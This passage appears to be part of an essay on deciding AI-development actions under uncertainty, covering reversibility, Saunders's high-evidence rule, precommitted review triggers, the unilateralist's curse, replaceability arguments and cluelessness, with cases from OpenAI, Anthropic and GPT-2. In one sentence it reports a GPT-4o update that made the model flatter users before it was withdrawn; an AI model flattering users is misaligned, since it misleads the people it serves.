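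*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. It recommends an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that in their model this gives the best guaranteed result, even though the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The proposed SAFE AI Act includes a similar power to limit how fast capabilities grow. But the paper's model has only one company, so it can't show what happens when a rival outside the regulator's reach goes faster.

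### How reversible the four actions are

Staged release is the easiest of the four actions to reverse, because the developer can cancel the next stage. The developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users.

A law on compute thresholds is harder to undo. A president canceled the American order in a day, but the EU has spent more than a year considering whether to move its threshold. Repealing a law also wouldn't close the political funds its opponents set up to fight it.

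Founders can leave a company but usually can't end it. OpenAI continued after Musk left, and Altman returned within five days after its board dismissed him. A published method is even harder to take back. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs will always know how.

Even so, the effect of an irreversible action can fade. If OpenAI published a method one year before someone else would have, its competitors gained a year, after which they would have had the method anyway. MichaelA similarly argues that if campaigners get politicians interested in an issue, then decide this was a mistake and stop, other priorities may push the issue aside. That makes a public warning more reversible than it looks, at least with politicians, though this is less true if the warning has already led an investor to pay for a new lab.

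*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* observes that a movement will almost certainly take an irreversible step eventually if it keeps getting the chance and always has at least some small probability of taking it. The same applies to a lab's safeguards. A non-profit lab with a 10% chance each year of giving investors a large share of control has a 65% chance of doing so within ten years. Founders who feel sure of their intentions may be considering only the first year's risk.

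### Saunders's rule and the risks of inaction

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders proposes a much stricter test than positive expected value. He worked at OpenAI for three years, on the teams responsible for keeping AI under control. He began thinking about such rules after a senior executive asked whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release a system that OpenAI had rated a critical risk.

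His rule is that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He says benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms aren't enough, but perhaps 10 times would be, if the people deciding are confident their estimates aren't wrong by a factor of 10. He also wants the case to examine harms as rigorously as benefits, and independent reviewers to check it.

The action with a 55% chance of success fails this test. Its expected good is 5.5 points and its expected harm 4.5, a ratio of about 1.2. With equal stakes, a ratio of 10 requires a 91% chance of success. The high threshold allows for errors in the estimates. If the estimated benefit could be three times too high and the estimated harm three times too low, the true ratio could be nine times lower than the estimated one. Expected good would still exceed expected harm after an error that large if the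 estimated ratio were 10, but not if it were 1.2.

Saunders says he fears the consequences of action more than those of inaction, because some failures are unrecoverable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies in effect that inaction can do unrecoverable harm too. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal" rather than to Russian roulette. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's line that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people now alive will die without better medicine.

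Bostrom has found a gap in the rule. A patient who will certainly die without an operation should usually accept a 30% risk of dying from it, although the benefit is only a little over twice the cost. Unlike the patient, however, an AI company chooses the risk for everyone. Saunders has a separate principle for this, that people making such decisions should seek authority from as broad a group as they can. Bostrom's analysis also counts only people who already exist. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that other important factors matter to an overall judgement. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations has a stronger reason to wait.

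Neither position works well as a rule for every case. By Saunders's rule, OpenAI's founders should not have started a lab on the evidence they had. Given how their safeguards turned out, that advice deserves more respect than it got, though it's still unknown whether the world would be safer without OpenAI. But the rule only works when one option counts as doing nothing, so it gives no clear answer about Mythos, where withholding the model from defenders also exposed other people to risk.

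The appeal to inaction has the opposite fault because it can excuse almost anything. Altman used a version of it in 2015 to justify founding OpenAI. Saunders asks people who argue this way to keep checking how close their rivals are and to work out how much worse it would be if a rival won. Checking how close rivals were might have exposed the false rumor that led OpenAI to rush out ChatGPT.

It therefore makes sense to use expected value for small, reversible steps and something like Saunders's margin for irreversible steps that could contribute to a disaster. Anyone who argues that waiting is worse than taking such a step should have to show it with the same rigor.

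### Measures that are good in many futures

Another approach is to look for actions with less uncertainty about whether they help or harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes robust decision making, in which planners test each strategy against hundreds of plausible futures to see where it fails, without having to agree on which future is most likely.

In his 2024 look back at GPT-2, Clark recommended having a few ideas that would be good in any future rather than betting confidently on one future. He still felt sure about one proposal from 2019, that governments should monitor what AI can do and how it affects society. *AI as Normal Technology* has a longer list, including whistleblower protection, reporting of harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. It leaves out publishing powerful models for anyone to download, because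 that might help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology but might make superintelligent AI harder to control.

According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), such measures also ease the dilemma over whether to regulate early or late, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Better monitoring is useful in both cases.

These measures may achieve little. Suppose one measure is worth 1 point in every future, and another is worth 10 points in half of them and −6 in the other half. The second is worth 2 points on average, so it may be sensible to choose the first and give up 1 point on average to avoid a 50% chance of a −6. But if preventing a catastrophe takes at least 5 points, only the second measure can prevent it, and it does so half the time.

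SB 53 has this problem. Almost everyone can accept published safety plans, partly because they don't stop a company from doing anything dangerous. Some of the other measures may also come too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends investments that are valuable across scenarios, but says many might not mature in time if human-level AI arrives as soon as some lab leaders expect.

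Broad agreement on the measures doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry them out, either. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favors making society more resilient but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for it, partly because politicians find it easier to justify restrictions on AI companies than changes to society at large.

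### Deciding in advance when to stop

Whichever rule people use, they can make mistakes easier to catch by writing down what they expect before they act. They should record what they expect the action to achieve and by when, what would probably happen without it, and which signs would suggest it is backfiring. They should also set a review date and state what will change if those signs appear.

For example, a company planning to give defenders early access to a hacking model might predict that no rival will have a similar one for six months, and that maintainers will patch half of the reported flaws within 90 days. It could treat a sharp rise in attacks on newly patched flaws as a sign that the plan was backfiring. After 90 days it would compare its predictions with what happened and, if necessary, report flaws only as fast as maintainers could fix them. Some events should trigger an earlier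 review, because a rival might release a similar model after sixteen days, as OpenAI did.

Planners need to choose carefully which signs will trigger action. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a plan's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that is too hard to reach lets harm build up unnoticed.

Most of this work has to come before an irreversible action, because a review held a year after a lab publishes a method can improve only the lab's next decision. Before publishing, the lab might try a smaller version, such as showing the method to a few outside researchers and asking what a competitor could do with it. Founders can't test a company on a small scale as easily, but they can write down when they would stop racing, as Saunders recommends. At that point, a lab could switch from making its models more capable to making them more reliable, and he doesn't expect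 it to close.

A company can also drop its own conditions, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. A plan is therefore more credible if someone outside the company can enforce it. Mengesha proposes that companies and government agencies file dated plans with a public authority, saying what they would do in particular emergencies. They could also put up money they would lose if they failed to act.

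## When others can act anyway, and when no estimate is justified

A lab that writes down its predictions and sets a review date can still go wrong if it plans as though it alone decides whether a step is taken. Often several groups can take the same step, and it happens if any one of them goes ahead. In other cases, nobody can defend even a rough estimate of whether the step would do good.

### The unilateralist's curse

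In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits but hadn't, so the person who was most optimistic about the idea made the decision for the whole continent.

When many people can each take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value tends to take it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

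Suppose five groups are considering an action that would do harm. Each judges it independently and has a 20% chance of mistakenly thinking it good. The chance that all five get it right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

With ten groups it would be 89%. Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards acting. The groups may underestimate the value of an action as often as they overestimate it, but the mistakes don't balance out, because a group that holds back can't stop the others.

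The 67% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. AI labs hire each other's staff and read the same papers, so they probably share many mistakes. If they shared all of them, the chance that at least one of five labs would take the harmful action would be 20%, the same as for a single lab.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, as Connor Leahy did before deciding not to release his copy of GPT-2. Sharing won't help if the evidence is dangerous to share, or if people still disagree after hearing it.

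Someone who can't consult the others able to take an action can instead lower their own estimate of its value. Their decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against it, which suggests that their estimate is too high. The winner of an auction may have paid too much for the same reason, as Armstrong (2016) notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the only person able to act should do so on any estimate above zero. If four people could each act, each should do so only on an estimate above 1, the size of a typical error in that model.

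People can also let the group decide, whatever their own view. If the five groups held a majority vote, the harmful action would go ahead only if at least three of them misjudged it, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Even letting one person decide by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the tallest, would lower the chance to 20%. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February, where they agreed on guidelines.

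A vote among AI companies would offer less protection. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an action is a bad idea may never get the means to take it. Anyone who decided in 2010 that building powerful AI was a mistake probably doesn't have a lab today, so the vote would leave out much of the opposition.

The principle would also have stopped some people who may have been right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, and a critic takes up this point in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because people were too deferential.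 Excessive deference is hard to find in AI, where money and fame often go to whoever acts first.

The curse also applies when one party can block a good action. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. If each had an independent 20% chance of misjudging a good one, at least one would veto it 67% of the time. A voluntary pause among the leading AI labs has the same weakness, since a single refusal can ruin it. A lab that is alone in refusing should therefore doubt its own judgement, just as it should if it alone were willing to release a risky model. But labs also refuse for commercial reasons, which this reasoning leaves out.

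### Releasing a model or founding a lab

The unilateralist's curse applies well to model releases. Several groups copied GPT-2, and when two students published their copy, it became public regardless of what the other groups decided. This doesn't show that the students were wrong, but it means OpenAI should have expected somebody to publish even if most of the field had agreed with its caution.

Bostrom and colleagues' analysis applies less well to founding a lab, because they assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Founders of safety-minded labs believe instead that AI will go better if they are the ones building it. A second lab also adds to the effects of the first, while releasing the same model a second time changes little.

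Still, the people who start such labs tend to be those most confident in their safeguards. People who doubt them stay out, as Wei Dai did when he turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic. Founders should therefore expect their safeguards to be weaker than they seem, as OpenAI's were.

### "Someone else will do it"

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defends a version of the founders' usual argument. If an engineer turns down a job at a petrochemical company, someone else will take it. Taking the job therefore makes people worse off only if the company emits more carbon dioxide than it would have with the replacement. MacAskill doesn't extend this argument to reprehensible jobs, such as working as a hit man.

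Replacements are seldom certain, though. Suppose one of the five groups knows the action is harmful but expects another group to take it. The chance that at least one of the other four will is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. By going ahead, the group raises the risk to 100%, an increase of 41 percentage points. If all five reason this way, the harmful action becomes certain even though none of them thinks it is good.

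People can also mistake a small difference for none. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarizes the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who accepts that an action isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference. In his example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch, and each is responsible for the loss of one lunch's worth of beans. An extra AI lab might similarly lead each of its rivals to cut only a few days of safety testing, too few for anyone to measure.

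Being replaceable can even count against taking part. *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants* (2017) argues that it is wrong for a lawyer to defend someone who should be punished when an equally capable lawyer would otherwise take the case. Likewise, a founder who says an equally careful lab would have appeared anyway gives up the main reason for founding their own.

Wisor (2014), in *The moral problem of worse actors*, discusses the oil company Talisman, which gave in to critics and sold its share of a project in Sudan to an Indian company less open to pressure over human rights. Wisor takes the middle position that preventing something much worse can justify an objectionable action, but that the action remains objectionable and brings extra duties. Whoever takes it should condemn it openly, push for rules that would make such choices rarer, and compensate the people it harms.

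By that standard, a lab that justifies its actions by pointing to worse rivals should campaign for laws that bind all developers. Anthropic's record is mixed. Amodei asked Congress to require waiting periods for every developer, but the company also circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws.

"Someone else will do it" can excuse an action when others are about to act, because one more actor may add little harm. But if others could act and have chosen not to, their restraint is evidence that the action is a bad idea. When OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT in 2022, Google and Anthropic were both holding chatbots back. Google was protecting its reputation, so its restraint was weak evidence of any wider danger. Anthropic's restraint was stronger evidence because it was holding back to work on safety.

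### Simple and complex cluelessness

People need an estimate before they can correct it for what others think. Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than the alternative's. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness in *Cluelessness* (2016).

Helping an old woman across the road delays both people slightly, which changes whom they meet and eventually which children strangers conceive. One of those children might become a dictator, but refusing to help might also lead to a dictator, and there is no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities cancel out when we calculate expected value, although the actual consequences almost certainly won't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

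Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect large indirect effects, both good and bad, and no clear way to weigh them. Mosquito nets save children from malaria, which probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out. The dispute over safety-minded labs is similar, since a new lab may raise the field's standards but may also make everyone hurry. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

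Some philosophers describe this kind of ignorance with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The earlier gamble between 10 points of good and 10 points of harm was worth +1 at a 55% chance of success. But if the evidence fits any chance of success from 40% to 70%, the expected value could be anywhere from −2 to +4. Under one common rule, an option is better only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Neither acting nor holding back does here, so the calculation doesn't favor either. More research would help only if it moved the whole range to one side of 50%.

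### Deciding while clueless

One response is to act on a best guess anyway. Greaves allows that this may be right, and that a rational person may have to settle on one probability. She notes that governments deciding whether to go to war, and people deciding whether to have children, face the same kind of complex and conflicting reasons, and that most people learn to accept this. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* also sees strong arguments for using single probabilities.

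The guess is arbitrary. If one person picks 45% and another picks 55% on the same evidence, they will do opposite things, and neither can show that the other has made a mistake. If either could act alone, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the more hopeful person's guess decides whether the action is taken.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, propose setting aside the effects one can't judge. They compare giving money to a charity that provides mosquito nets with giving it to one that grants wishes to sick children, using invented values:

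| Who is affected | Nets | Wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Sick child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations, if resources run out | −100 | −100 |
| Future generations, if they don't | 50 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% with the wishes and anywhere from 30% to 80% with the nets. The total expected value is therefore 6 for the wishes and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so neither is clearly better. *Bracketing* means finding the largest group of people for whom the comparison is clear and choosing the option that is better for them. Here that group is the two children, for whom the nets are better by 10 to 1.

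Clifton acknowledges several problems in his plainer account, also called *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Two such groups sometimes favor opposite choices, in which case bracketing gives no more guidance than the ordinary calculation. Clifton and his colleagues also have no satisfactory way to decide when to gather information that might change the answer.

Bracketing faces a more serious difficulty in AI safety, because people found safety-minded labs to prevent a catastrophe. If they can't tell whether a lab makes one more or less likely, bracketing may lead them to ignore that effect and judge the lab by its useful products. That standard would justify almost any successful AI company. One commenter on Clifton's account objected that AI might soon kill the people the nets save, so its dangers aren't only in the far future. Another replied that there is little evidence about whether any particular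 project would prevent or cause such a catastrophe.

People can also base their choices on other reasons, such as duties to keep promises and tell the truth. Clifton similarly suggests that people who give weight to several moral theories might set aside the theory that gives no answer and follow common-sense morality. Such duties are relevant to some disputes about AI labs. For example, a duty to keep public promises counts against Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, whatever the effect on the race.

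But Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so people who believe in duties face cluelessness too. Familiar duties also leave many choices open, such as whether a researcher should publish a training method.

### Clueless or only uncertain?

Anyone whose action turned out badly has an interest in saying that nobody could have known. A fair test of that claim is whether well-placed people gave reasons at the time that later events could confirm or refute, even if those reasons proved wrong. With enough critics, some will be right by luck, so counting only the successful predictions would make events look more predictable than they were.

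By this test, the people deciding about GPT-2 and compute thresholds were only uncertain. Howard couldn't say whether withholding GPT-2 would help or harm, but his estimates of cost and timing could soon be checked against other groups' copies. Hooker's claim that compute was a poor guide to capability could be checked within months against DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic's forecast of when a rival would match Mythos also counts as a checkable estimate, even though it was wrong.

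OpenAI's leaders had early warnings too, from Alexander about openness and from Karpathy about money. Yet even people who know how things turned out disagree about whether founding OpenAI did good, because there is no agreed way to weigh a strong rival to Google and greater public awareness of AI against a faster race. The founders were therefore only uncertain about many of the separate effects but close to clueless about the total.

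Public warnings are a similar case. Some people feared early on that talk of danger would start an arms race or make AI researchers hostile to the subject, and later events could test those fears. But the warnings attracted both builders and safety researchers, and those events could not settle whether the builders did more harm than the safety researchers did good.

Publishing RLHF comes closest to real cluelessness. In 2017 a critic could have made a testable prediction that the method would help companies sell AI. But nobody can test Christiano's argument that withholding it would have made later progress more abrupt. The researchers who published the method had no evidence for deciding how much weight to give that possibility against the risk of speeding up AI.
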